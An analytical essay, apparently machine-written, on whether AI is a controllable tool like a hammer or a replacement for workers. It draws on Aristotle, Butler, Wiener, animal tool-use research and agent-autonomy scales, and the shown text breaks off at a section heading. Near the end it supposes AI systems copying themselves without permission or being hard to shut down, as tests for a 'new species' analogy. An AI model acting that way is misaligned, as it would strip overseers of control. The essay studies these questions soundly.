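# Should people fear machines if they do not fear hammers and calculators?

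## The two arguments and where they come from

The tool argument is a common answer to worries about robots and artificial intelligence (AI). A hammer hits harder than a fist and a calculator adds faster than an accountant, but nobody fears either, because each does what its user wants and then stops. On this view, new machines are no different. The usual reply is the replacement argument. Its supporters agree about hammers and calculators, but point out that a hammer does only one thing and a carpenter has to do the rest of the job. A robot that could strike, measure, calculate and decide what to build next might do the whole job without a carpenter.

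The comparison with tools comes in many versions. In *Why AI Harm To Jobs and Humanity are Vastly Over-Hyped*, the industry analyst Bersin (2025) likens AI to a leaf-blower. The buyer keeps the broom and still has to bag the leaves, but moves them ten times faster and has time for the hedges, while the recyclers get more leaves. Bersin expects automation to keep moving people to higher-level work forever. Vanamölder and Vanamölder's *Praise tools!* compares AI to the cordless drill and the word processor, which let amateurs do passable work while professionals still did better work with the same equipment. Hardcore Software's *From Typewriters to Transformers* uses the example of the calculator, which teachers once opposed for fear that pupils would not learn to add. Engineers now use it instead of the slide rule and get far more done.

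These writers all use the comparison to reassure people about work and skill. Others use it to reassure people who fear that AI could intend to harm them. JNS's *The dangers of AI* describes AI as a tool that cannot "plot" to kill anyone, though people must handle it as carefully as any other powerful tool.

### The arguments in steps

The tool argument has five premises, of which the fourth is meant to follow from the three before it:

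1. People have long made things that are stronger or faster than themselves.
2. These things have stayed under human control.
3. New machines are things of the same kind.
4. So new machines will stay under human control too.
5. People need not fear what is under human control.

The step to premise 4 is an induction from a track record, and it is only as strong as the similarity between the tools in that record and the machines in question. If hammers stayed under control because they cannot move by themselves, their record is weak evidence about machines that can. Premise 5 is a separate claim, since someone could accept every claim about control and still ask who has it and what that person means to do with it.

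The replacement argument also has five:

1. Each tool exceeds people in one capability and needs a person for the rest.
2. A robot could join these capabilities and add what the person supplied.
3. It could then do the job alone.
4. If it costs less than the worker, employers will use it.
5. People then lose work, income and bargaining power.

Premises 2 and 3 of this argument are claims about what engineers could build, while premises 4 and 5 are claims about economies. Premise 5 is the boldest because it moves from one job that a machine has taken to the position of workers in general. The argument does not require a machine to disobey anyone.

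As a working definition, a *tool* is a thing a person uses for their own purpose, though philosophers dispute the exact boundaries. *Automation* means having a machine do a task, or a step of one, that a person did before. A *robot* is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically under the direction of a program. A *large language model* (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, so it can answer questions, draft documents and write computer code. An *AI agent* is an AI system that gets a goal from someone, chooses its own steps and acts on them, often by using software or equipment. Many current agents are built around an LLM.

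*Human control* is the ability of people to direct a machine, foresee roughly what it will do, stop it in time and correct it. *Generality* is the range of tasks one system can do without anyone rebuilding it for each, and a calculator has very little of it. Economists call a machine a *complement* to a worker if it makes the worker's labour more valuable, and a *substitute* if it does what the worker did, so that employers need less of that labour. In Bersin's account, the leaf-blower is a complement to the gardener. But it also replaces an hour of sweeping, so it would be a substitute for a gardener who sold only sweeping.

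### Two fears

People who say they fear machines may mean that nobody will be able to control the machines, or that the machines will take their jobs. Burck (1964) already distinguished these fears in *Will the computer outwit man?*, published in *Fortune*. He listed the fears that computers would cause more unemployment than the economy could bear, that they would grow intelligent enough to push most people into a humiliating, inferior role, and that people would voluntarily hand over their moral and social decisions. Burck dismissed the worry about unemployment, predicting that people would remember the computer for keeping American growth going. The other two fears are both about control, which people might lose to a superior machine or give up for convenience.

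Sixty-two years later, an article in the same magazine combined the fears. According to Fortune (2026), experts have long predicted that technology would take people's jobs and then get rid of the people, and both predictions deserve doubt. The article points out that by 2025 it was hard to find cases where LLMs had taken over large numbers of jobs, that layoffs attributed to AI increasingly seemed to have other causes, and that adding robots in manufacturing is associated with employment growth. This evidence is relevant to the fear of losing work, but not to whether anyone could stop a machine that went wrong.

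Either fear can come true without the other. Obedient robots could replace all the workers in a factory while its owner kept full control, and a machine that replaced nobody could still do damage before anyone could turn it off. The two fears may also be connected. Workers who are no longer needed may have less say in how others use the machines, so the loss of work could lead to a loss of control for most people, even if a few owners keep it.

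### Aristotle and Butler

The idea behind the replacement argument is much older than computers. Aristotle, in *Politics*, Book I, chapter 4, treats property as a set of instruments for living and calls the slave "an animated instrument". He imagines instruments that could do their work on command or by anticipating what their master wanted, like the statues of Daedalus and the tripods of the god Vulcan, which moved by themselves in legend. If the shuttle could weave and the lyre could play without a hand on them, Aristotle says, architects would not need servants and masters would not need slaves.

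Aristotle meant this to explain why masters needed slaves, not to predict the future. Still, the passage contains most of the replacement argument in one sentence, and it happens to separate the fear of being replaced from the fear of losing control. The instruments remain perfectly under control, since they carry out the master's will even before he speaks, but he no longer needs the people who used to hold them. Aristotle writes from the master's side and does not say what would become of the servants.

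The best-known early statement of the fear of losing control is in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). Butler's traveller comes to a country whose people gave up advanced machinery centuries before, and he translates the treatise that persuaded them. Its writer compares the rapid improvement of machines with the slow development of animals and plants, and concludes that machines will in time supplant the human race. He expects machines to go from servants to masters without a revolt, by steps too small for anyone to notice, because people already feed, tend and repair the engines and would suffer terribly without them.

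A second Erewhonian writer answers him that machines are limbs people keep outside their bodies. A spade lengthens the forearm, and other animals differ from humans chiefly in that all their limbs are attached to them. On this view, fearing a new machine makes about as much sense as fearing one's own hand. This is a very pure version of premise 3 of the tool argument, that new machines are the same kind of thing as the old. He loses the argument in the novel, and the Erewhonians destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years. Butler was writing satire, so neither treatise is necessarily his settled opinion. But the writer who fears machines recognizes that people can become unable to give a machine up, which the second writer overlooks.

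### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He held both fears, and the fear for work came first. According to Pessimists Archive, he drafted an article on the machine age in 1949 at the request of an editor at *The New York Times*. In a passage from a later *Times* piece about him, reprinted by BeyondTHC, Wiener warned of an industrial revolution of "unmitigated cruelty" if factories adopted the new machines while still valuing people as they did then. Soon afterwards, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he predicted an abrupt and final end to the demand for purely repetitive factory labour.

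In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked a belief very close to the tool argument. He wrote that people commonly assume nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it, and infer that people can interfere at any time with a machine they made. This was why they had laughed at Butler. Wiener replied that the machines of Butler's day had involved only power, while the new ones also involved some degree of thinking and communication, so assumptions that had seemed safe a generation earlier no longer applied. In effect, he accepted the good record of older machines and denied premise 3.

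Wiener's example was a program that played checkers. A simple version scores each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained and freedom to move, and plays the move with the highest score. Since its weights never change, an opponent can learn how it plays. A learning version periodically reviews its earlier games and calculates which weights would have fitted the won games better than the lost ones. After 10 to 20 hours of this, the program clearly outplayed its programmer. Wiener concluded that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers. This is rather weak evidence of lost control, because the programmer had still chosen the list of factors and anyone could have switched the machine off.

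The stronger part of the article concerns time. A machine may be correctable in principle and still finish its task before anyone understands what it is doing, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even though his brakes work. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory runs as programmed throughout, and the owner could switch it off, but he doesn't know in time that he should.

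Aristotle had thought self-working instruments could replace slaves, but Wiener thought sufficiently intelligent machines would bring back a problem slaveholders had faced. Masters want a slave to be intelligent enough to be useful and also subservient, but Wiener argued that a slave cannot be completely both. He thought that clever Greek slaves in Rome must often have controlled their less intelligent masters.

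Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. According to the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or lesser ones that follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He told Burck that his program beat him through memory, accuracy and speed, without any technique that a person could not know, and that machines would continue to need people to show them how to proceed. He allowed one exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people, but said that anyone building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same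 night.

Samuel and Wiener both knew what the program did, but they disagreed about what it showed. Samuel thought it was enough that a person had supplied the learning routine, while Wiener looked at the results of the learning, which that person had not foreseen. If supplying a learning routine counts as putting in everything the machine later learns, Samuel's claim is true of every learning machine and so cannot be used to tell a safe one from a dangerous one. It also fails to address Wiener's example of the bottle factory. Wiener was partly to blame for this, since he filled the end of his article with genies and a magic monkey's paw. But his point about time applies even to a machine without a will, as long as its instructions are slightly wrong and it runs faster than its supervisor.

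Samuel still held his view two decades later, when he drafted comments on Wiener's work saying that Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified" (Samuel, 1981). He had a fair case based on the record up to then. Wiener had underrated difficulties such as giving machines usable vision, which had held back the automatic factory, and repetitive factory work had not suddenly ended. But Samuel also conceded that computers would be displacing many more white-collar workers than factory hands if a growing economy did not have an insatiable demand for data processing. His reassurance about jobs therefore depended on demand keeping up with the machines, not on whether machines have wills.

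### The dispute today

Samuel's defence was still in use in 2014, when the robot maker Rodney Brooks argued in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* that a malevolent machine would need intentions and a deep understanding of people, and that both were probably centuries away. He pointed to the Roomba, his former company's robot vacuum cleaner, which treats a person in its path like any other obstacle. Brooks may well have been right about malice, but the bottle factory example involves none.

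Others now deny that AI is a tool. In an interview on *The Daily Show*, the historian Yuval Harari said that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". He called it the first technology that can make decisions and invent ideas by itself, and said it could take power away from people. Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, quotes this remark in *AI is not an agent* (2025) and rejects it. She describes three ways of seeing AI, as a competitor that displaces people, as an equal collaborator, and as a tool controlled by a person. She places Harari in the first group and defends the third view. She writes that an agent acts with forethought and intention, and regulates and reflects on its own conduct, and that machines cannot at present do these things.

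Harari and Margaryan disagree partly about what the word "agent" means. Harari calls something an agent if it makes decisions, while Margaryan reserves the term for a being with intentions and self-reflection. A program that receives a goal and picks its own steps would be an agent by his definition but not by hers, though both could describe its behaviour in the same way. Margaryan also says she is denying only that current machines are agents, so her view cannot support premise 4 of the tool argument for machines in the more distant future.

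Perhaps more importantly, Margaryan says that AI *should* remain firmly under human control, whereas the tool argument requires the claim that it *will*. Her essay gives some reason to doubt that this will happen by itself. She warns that people may come to depend on the tools and on the logic built into them, which is close to what Butler's fearful writer said about steam engines. She also cites the philosopher Thomas Fuchs's idea that when people seem to lose their agency to machines, it really passes to those who design and control the machines. If he is right, a machine could be under human control while most people had no control over it.

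The public's view of the matter is easier to measure. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) recruited 12,933 Americans through an online survey platform between May 2023 and August 2024, about a thousand in each of twelve months. The sample closely matched the US population on gender, ethnicity, education and age. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like" in their own words. The researchers removed unusable answers, including 276 that looked as if a chatbot had written them, which left 11,790 metaphors. They used software to group these by meaning, then merged the groups by hand into twenty kinds.

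Tools were the most common comparison, but they made up only 10% of the answers (1,233 people), level with brains and just ahead of search engines at 9%. Cheng and colleagues counted hammers, calculators, engines and Swiss Army knives as tools. One participant compared AI to a very smart scientific calculator that still needs input to give an accurate output, which is premise 1 of the replacement argument almost word for word. The least common comparison on the list was a thief, at 0.5% (57 people). Some of them meant stolen writing and drawings, and others meant stolen jobs. People who chose it also tended to trust AI less. The question was how AI works, so the gap between 10% and 0.5% doesn't measure how few people are afraid, and someone who thinks of a calculator may still worry about losing a job in accounts.

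The answers also changed over the period. To score how human a metaphor made AI seem, Cheng and colleagues had a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34%, and a separate score for warmth rose by 41%, while perceived competence fell by 8%. Participants compared AI less often with computers and search engines and more often with teachers, friends and assistants. One participant who chose the assistant explained that you can delegate certain tasks to AI, though it makes mistakes.

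## What makes something a tool, and what the comparison proves

Premise 3 of the tool argument is that new machines are the same kind of thing as hammers and calculators. Wiener denied this and the second writer in *Erewhon* assumed it, but neither explained how to tell whether it is true. Any two things are alike in countless ways. People designed both the hammer and the factory robot, and both contain metal and cost money, but none of that affects whether anyone can stop the robot. Premise 3 supports the conclusion only if the new machines share whatever kept the old ones under control.

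### How an argument from analogy works

Paul Bartha describes the form of an argument by analogy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). A source resembles a target in some known respects and has a further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too. In the tool argument, the sources are hammers and calculators, the target is a robot or an AI system, and the further feature is staying under human control.

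Counting resemblances is a poor way to judge an argument from analogy. Bartha borrows an example from Peter Achinstein, who noticed that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Each relation holds between a thing and itself, holds in both directions, and holds between A and C whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments do too.

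The philosopher of science Mary Hesse offered a way to see what is missing in such cases. In a 1966 book, she listed the features of the source and the target in two columns. She called the resemblances across the columns horizontal relations and the connections between features within each column vertical relations, and she required the vertical relations to be causal. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science credits her with the idea that causal relations hold each side of an analogy together. She also rejected any analogy in which the target was known to lack something essential to how the source works. For instance, physicists had modelled the conduction of heat on the flow of a fluid, and on Hesse's view they had to abandon the analogy once they learned that heat is not conserved.

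Bartha thinks these conditions are on the right track but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because points attracted electricity in the laboratory and lightning shared twelve other properties with electricity, such as its colour and crooked path. It was a good argument, though Franklin knew of no cause linking those twelve properties to attraction by points. Bartha therefore requires a clear connection, causal or otherwise, between the known similarities and the further feature in the source, and no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the target.

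The hammer does well on the first of these tests if the feature chosen is that it cannot move by itself. This keeps it under control, because every blow begins with somebody's arm and ends when the arm stops. Strength is the wrong feature, since a sledgehammer hits far harder than a tack hammer, yet both stay where people put them. The control depends on someone holding the hammer, so one that slips off a scaffold is under nobody's control until it lands. A robot with a battery and a program can start moving with no hand on it, which is just the kind of critical difference that Bartha has in mind.

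Speed is an even worse basis for the comparison, although premise 1 of the tool argument mentions it alongside strength. Bartha discusses the suggestion that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but cold works against life, so the closer resemblance makes the argument weaker. Similarly, a calculator and a program that trades shares are both much faster than people, but this resemblance counts against control because speed leaves people less time to step in, as Wiener's slow driver found.

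The calculator is under control for a somewhat different reason from the hammer. Once somebody presses the keys, it works through the steps without help, but the worst it can do, whatever keys they press, is display a wrong number. So the claim that "tools have always stayed under control" groups together tools that stayed under control for different reasons, and anyone who wants to extend it to a new machine has to say which of those reasons still applies.

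It also matters how much the comparison is supposed to prove. Bartha distinguishes an analogy that makes an idea worth investigating from one that makes it probable. The long record of harmless machines may well justify taking the reassuring view seriously. But telling people they need not be afraid requires a high probability that control over machines will last.

### Is control part of what "tool" means?

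A defender of the tool argument could reply that nobody needs a list of features, because AI is a tool and tools are things their users control. But this argument seems to work only if "tool" changes its meaning between the premises and the conclusion. If "tool" means a thing its user controls, the argument is circular, because calling AI a tool already assumes that people control it. If "tool" only means a thing that people use for some purpose, AI is obviously a tool, but it doesn't follow that anyone controls it.

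Researchers who study animals have probably tried hardest to define tools, because they need to decide which behaviour counts as tool use. In *Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use*, the computer scientists St. Amant and Horton (2007) compare the main proposals. In 1970, Jane van Lawick-Goodall described a tool as an external object that extends the mouth or beak, hand or claw. Benjamin Beck's stricter 1980 definition became the standard. It requires that the object be unattached, that the user hold or carry it during or just before use, and that the user be responsible for its "proper and effective orientation". When Robert Shumaker, Kristina Walkup and Beck revised Beck's book in 2011, they kept the orientation requirement but allowed some attached objects. St. Amant and Horton's own definition begins with "the exertion of control over a freely manipulable external object", and they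 argue that Beck's requirement that the object be unattached was a proxy for control.

The stricter definitions do include control, but these researchers watch the animal and judge how well it controls the object before they decide whether to call this tool use. The tool argument instead infers control from the fact that something is called a tool. St. Amant and Horton treat control as a matter of degree. A monkey that knocks branches loose as it flees is not using tools, even if the branches discourage its pursuer. A chimpanzee that cracks a nut with a stone is using one, and they would hesitate to deny this even if the stone slipped from its grasp and still hit the nut.

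These definitions also require rather little control. On St. Amant and Horton's account, a vulture that drops a stone at an egg and misses has still used a tool, because it directed the stone towards a goal. It did not have to control what the stone did next. A person who types an instruction into an AI system might meet a comparable standard every time, and the system could still do something that nobody foresaw or could stop. The lack of later control hardly matters with sticks and stones, because they take no further steps.

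Looser definitions leave out control. Reed College's *Cross-Species Tool Use* quotes one from a textbook by Wynne and Udell, which defines a tool as an external object that someone uses to help gain a desired end. A land mine fits this definition, since armies use mines to keep people off a piece of ground, yet a buried mine can kill a farmer decades after the war. AI clearly fits the definition too, but that doesn't help the defender of the tool argument, because a tool in this sense can still be dangerous.

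The defender can avoid this circular reasoning by not relying on the word "tool". They can instead name the features that keep ordinary tools under control, such as being unable to move unless someone moves them or being able to do only one harmless thing, and argue that a particular machine has them. People can then check Premise 3, which may be true of some machines and false of others.

### Where writers have drawn the line

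Writers on the factory system distinguished tools from machines long before AI. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers, wrote in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832) that a machine is a union of simple tools driven by a single source of power. Karl Marx developed the idea in *Capital* (1867), where the distinction depends on whether a worker or a mechanism holds the tool. Once a machine is moving, it performs with its own tools the operations that a worker used to perform with similar ones, and it can hold many more of them than a worker can. Marx rejected the view that people power tools while animals, water or steam power machines, because it would make an ox-drawn plough a machine and a very fast loom worked by one labourer's hand only a tool.

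The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon extended this idea in *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958). He thought that the craftsman had been the bearer of tools until industrial machines took over that role, which left people either to serve the machines or to organise them. All three accounts are useful for the replacement argument, since they describe the point at which a person stops holding the tool. They are much less useful for understanding the fear of losing control, since the mill owner could still stop a power loom after it had taken over the weaver's work.

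Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, drew a very similar line in a speech in October 2025 but applied it to present-day AI. According to the transcript in O'Reilly's *Jet Planes for the Mind* (2025), Huang called Excel, Word and web browsers tools because people use them, and then said that AI "is work" because it consists of workers that can use tools. Nvidia's engineers use an AI system called Cursor, which writes code by working in an ordinary code editor. On this account, a robotaxi contains an invisible chauffeur whose tool is the car. Huang's point was partly commercial. He put the market for software tools at about a trillion dollars, and the market for work is far larger. Nvidia makes the chips that AI runs on, so it benefits if buyers think this way.

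Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of books on computing, answered that any complex software is a worker by this test. Amazon's website searches a catalogue of millions of items, calls one program to work out the tax and another to take the payment, and sends instructions to warehouse robots, warehouse staff and delivery drivers. People used to do much of this. O'Reilly had written in 2016 that the programs at companies like Google were the workers and the software developers were their managers. Even the spinning machines that Marx described worked with tools, so using tools cannot be what is new about AI.

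But O'Reilly's example does not establish that AI is a tool either. A website that gives orders to drivers is not much like a screwdriver, and he says that software has always been on the border between tool and worker. He also concedes that Amazon's site follows paths that programmers laid down, while AI can deal with situations they did not anticipate. That difference matters for control, because people can inspect a fixed path in advance.

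O'Reilly's stronger argument is that a person still starts the AI, wants the result and judges whether it is good. In his view, the AI chooses only how to do the work. This seems right as a description of most AI use in 2025, but it is a weaker reason for reassurance, because the owner of Wiener's bottle factory also chose the goal and started the machinery. O'Reilly adds that when he asked the chatbot Claude, it gave a precise account of why it was more like a tool than a worker. However, he had already given it a draft of his article, so its answer was hardly independent evidence.

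A year later, programmers had a similar argument. In an article of 11 October 2026, Rich Hickey, the creator of the programming language Clojure, claimed that LLMs are automation and not tools because nobody can wield them. The next day, the programmer Huahai (2026) reported and rejected this claim in *AI Is a Tool. Using It Well Takes Skill*, pointing out that automation can be part of a tool. A compiler translates code into instructions for the computer without anyone directing each operation, and a spreadsheet recalculates by itself. People wield both by choosing the inputs, checking the results and deciding what to do next. Huahai thinks they can wield an LLM in the same way, for example by asking it to explain some code, challenging the explanation, and testing and rejecting the change it proposes.

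This is a good answer to the claim that *nobody* can wield an LLM. It applies best when a person takes part at every turn, as in Huahai's example, and less well to an AI agent left running overnight. Huahai recognises the difference and ends by contrasting skilled use of an instrument with delegating work without enough understanding or oversight. He also admits that LLMs are unpredictable, but argues that they are still tools because a tool "does not stop being a tool because it is difficult to control". He may be right about what "tool" means, but if so, we can't tell whether an LLM is under control from the fact that it is a tool.

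### Seven cases on four scales

Since attempts to draw a single dividing line keep failing, using several scales at once may help. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions of an agent from computer science, some stricter than others. Russell and Norvig's textbook (1995) defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, which would include a thermostat. Franklin and Graesser (1997) required an agent to pursue its own agenda over time. Shavit and colleagues (2023) required its actions to keep contributing to goals without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. None of these three definitions mentions the self-reflection that Margaryan expects of an agent, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not require humanlike mental states either.

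They are more interested in what the definitions share. They find autonomy, efficacy and the pursuit of goals in all seven, add generality, which not every definition mentions, and grade each property from 0 to 5. *Autonomy* is how far a system can act without direction from the people it acts for, from complete dependence to performing all tasks without oversight. *Efficacy* combines how much the system can change its surroundings with what those surroundings are. A system scores lower if it is confined to a simulation than if it affects the world through what people do with its output, and higher still if it moves physical things itself. *Goal complexity* rises from no goal, through a single goal pursued directly, to goals that the system must break into many parts and balance against each other. *Generality* rises from no task or a single task to every kind of human mental work.

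Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to other software. Their scores are in the last two rows below, where Claude is a proxy for a coding agent, an AI agent that writes, runs and corrects programs. The other five rows are estimates based on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definitions.

| Case | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | If the user walks away |
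|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | It lies where it is |
| Pocket calculator | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | It finishes the sum and waits |
| Thermostat | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | It keeps switching the heating on and off |
| Sheepdog | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | It may carry on, stop or chase the sheep |
| Aircraft autopilot | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | It keeps flying the set course |
| Chat assistant | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | It finishes the answer and waits |
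| Coding agent | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | It works on until it finishes, fails or reaches a limit |

The two AI models date from 2022 and 2024, so the last two rows probably understate what current systems can do. Some of the estimates are also debatable, partly because the scales were meant for AI. Another reason is that the autonomy scale combines how many tasks a system can do with how little supervision it gets. A thermostat is near the bottom because it has only one task, although running for months unsupervised would otherwise put it near the top.

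The table has no obvious point where tools end. Only the hammer scores zero. Everything below it does at least one step on its own, including the calculator that usually appears beside the hammer in the tool argument. The table also has no column for strength or speed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also scored AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, and gave it only 1 for efficacy because it can affect nothing except the game. This supports the part of the tool argument that says a machine can far exceed people at something and be no threat to them.

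A thermostat switches the heating on and off while its owner sleeps, whereas a hammer needs a person to direct each blow. People leave the thermostat unattended because it can do only one thing, they know what that is, and the worst result is usually a cold or overheated house. An autopilot can do far more damage, so airlines keep trained pilots beside it. People trust both devices for these reasons, not because they are called tools.

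The calculator and the chat assistant have the same score for efficacy, since both affect the world only through the people who read their output, but efficacy can't be the only thing that matters in comparing them. In *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models*, Shneiderman (2026) reports an exchange with Chirag Shah, who studies how people search for information. Shneiderman had written that any computing machine is "just a tool (or a supertool)". Shah accepted this as a statement about what AI is, but objected that AI systems change what their users believe they know and weaken their motivation to learn, while a hammer does neither. A person who relies on a chat assistant may lose some of the knowledge needed to notice its mistakes, whereas misreading a calculator results in one wrong sum.

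Proving that an AI system is an agent and not a tool does not prove that people will lose control of it, any more than calling it a tool proves that they will keep it. A sheepdog has wants of its own, which the table has no column for, and it works out of its handler's reach. St. Amant and Horton leave such cases outside their definition because they are unsure whether an animal that acts through a second animal to influence a third is using a tool. Yet shepherds have controlled dogs for a very long time, relying on training, breeding over many generations, and their ability to overpower the dog if they have to.

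None of these explanations applies easily to the coding agent. It can act without a person directing each step, it is not limited to one harmless task, and people have not had centuries to breed it. It may still be controllable, but the evidence for that has to come from coding agents and the conditions under which they run.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also argue that a more autonomous system is valuable because it needs less human effort, and that it can only become more autonomous if people direct it or check it less often. This connects the two fears, because the autonomy that would let a machine do a job without the worker also weakens supervision. With a hammer, the same worker always supplies both the effort and the supervision.

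### A kind of thing or a way of using it

Much of the disagreement so far would disappear if "tool" described how someone uses a thing rather than what the thing is. Animal studies suggest defining it this way. St. Amant and Horton compare a wasp that pounds the ground flat with a pebble and a chimpanzee that pounds a nut against the ground to open it. The two movements may be physically alike, and both may flatten the earth. St. Amant and Horton count only the pebble as a tool, because the wasp is trying to change the ground, while the chimpanzee is trying to open the nut itself. They also accept that a macaque uses a tool when it brandishes an infant to deter an attacker, because it handles the infant as if it were an inanimate object. St. Amant later admitted in a piece for Oxford University Press (2012) that such judgments depend on terms that are hard to define, and asked whether wasps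 really have goals.

The philosopher David Holtgrave, in *An Agent or a Tool?*, draws on Martin Heidegger to reach a similar view. A list of a hammer's properties does not show what it is for. Hammers are for driving nails, nails are for joining boards, and boards are for making walls that keep out the weather. If people printed their houses instead, the hammer would no longer be a tool for building, even though the hammer itself had not changed. On this account, an AI system becomes a tool by having a place in such a network of uses, for instance when doctors use it to make the diagnoses they need to choose treatments.

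Holtgrave tests this with a painter who buys a robot that paints to order. At first it draws single lines well but gets complicated pictures wrong. Over time the painter learns how to instruct it and what to expect, until using the robot is no different from using a brush. Visitors who see the robot at work think it made the picture, but Holtgrave says this is only because they lack the painter's practical knowledge. In his view, chance does not change this, because someone who throws dice on purpose is still the only agent involved.

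The example is persuasive for paintings because a bad one hurts nobody and the painter can throw it away and try again. Where one mistake can do serious harm, people may not be able to learn what a machine will do by watching it go wrong. Holtgrave calls it somewhat speculative to claim either that people can gain this kind of knowledge of AI or that they can't. He also accepts that a labourer on a building site might be both an agent and a tool. If so, a tool can misunderstand an order, refuse it or walk off the site, and calling a machine a tool offers little reassurance.

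The way companies build AI products also supports the idea that use matters. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that a single model's scores can vary enormously with the environment and the software that developers connect it to. The same LLM can answer questions in a chat window, where it stops after each reply, or run as a coding agent that keeps working on its own. It would be strange to say that it becomes a different kind of thing when somebody gives it permission to run programs.

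A person can also end up serving a machine instead of using it. In *The Reverse-Centaur's Guide to AI* (2026), Cory Doctorow calls someone who gets help from a machine, such as by driving a car or using autocomplete, a centaur. A reverse centaur is a person who serves as the machine's appendage. His example is an Amazon delivery driver whose van has AI cameras that watch the driver's eyes and mouth and report missed quotas to the boss. The cameras are still a tool, but the driver isn't the one using them. Techdirt's *How To Think About AI* (2026) takes up the distinction and argues that AI is very useful when it helps a person reach a goal and tends to do badly when it replaces the person's input and thinking.

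If "tool" describes a use, those who call AI a tool are often recommending that people use it as one. O'Reilly says people can treat AI as a worker or a tool. He thinks executives who see a worker will tend to automate what their company already does, while those who see a tool will push employees to solve harder problems. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, wants to relocate AI among what Heidegger called ready-to-hand equipment, which a skilled user stops noticing until it breaks. Most of Shneiderman's paper proposes adding buttons, menus and sliders to the blank box where people type their requests, to give them more control over the result. These may all be good recommendations, but people need a recommendation only where they could do otherwise, and the tool argument requires a prediction that they will use AI as a tool.

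In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) discuss the worry that nobody will be answerable for decisions once public offices use AI. They reply that such gaps in accountability result from how people design the technology and the office. Officials can avoid them by keeping clear lines of human accountability and making sure that staff can check the system's work. Schmitz and Bryson reject the idea that AI must be either a mere tool or a being with moral status. They also note that treating AI as a tool is difficult in practice, because people normally think of tools as having a definite purpose, while a few global providers now sell systems for almost any purpose and increasingly present them as agents.

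Not everything depends on use, though, because the way a thing works limits how people can use it. A hammer works only when a person wields it, so nobody can leave it to build a shed by itself, however careless they are or however much money it would save. A coding agent's user can supervise it closely or leave it to work alone, so whether a person takes part depends on what people choose to do and on the incentives their employers and competitors create.

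### A hired worker or a new species

People who reject the comparison with tools often replace it with another, which should have to pass the same tests. One replacement is Huang's comparison with a worker. Employers can direct people cleverer than themselves, but employees mostly do what they are told for reasons that machines may lack, so employers may not manage very capable machines as well. Schmitz and Bryson explain that institutions govern their staff through the staff's responsiveness to penalty. Officials value promotion, need their income and don't want to spend part of a limited life in prison. These facts connect being an employee with being manageable, so human workers meet Bartha's first test. A program that has no career and no fear of prison differs from them in this respect.

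The same difference undermines the frightening version of the comparison. Workers sometimes steal, strike or take their employer's customers, largely because they have lives and interests outside the job. Before concluding that AI workers will rebel, we would have to show that AI systems have something that plays the same role. They might, and it need not resemble human resentment, but calling them "workers" is not evidence that they do.

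The comparison supports the replacement argument much better. Employers pay workers to get tasks done, and they have the same reason to use a machine, whether or not it has feelings. No comparison can show how many of those tasks a machine can do, because that is a question of fact.

The other rival comparison is between advanced AI and a new species. The fearful writer in *Erewhon* made it when he compared the progress of machines with that of animals and plants. One species usually displaces another because its members reproduce, compete for the same food or land, and pass on whatever helped them succeed. Machines so far depend on people to build them, power them and decide which designs to keep. That makes their history look more like breeding than natural selection, and breeders choose animals partly for being useful and easy to handle. Sheepdogs are another species, descended from wolves,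 but comparing AI to them would suggest that people keep control.

The species comparison would be stronger if machines copied themselves without permission or obtained their own resources, or if the versions hardest to shut down were the ones that spread. It would then rest on observed facts that match the causes of displacement in nature. Without such facts, it can show only that the possibility deserves investigation, which is the role Bartha allows a modest analogy. Neither this comparison nor the one with hammers is enough to predict whether people will stay in charge.

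## What it takes to keep a machine under control

Premise 2 of the tool argument is that machines stronger or faster than people have stayed under human control, and premise 4 is that new machines will too. Both premises treat control as one ability, but it combines four, and people can keep some of them while losing others. They may direct a machine without foreseeing what it will do, or see it go wrong and be unable to stop it in time.

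### Directing, foreseeing, stopping and correcting

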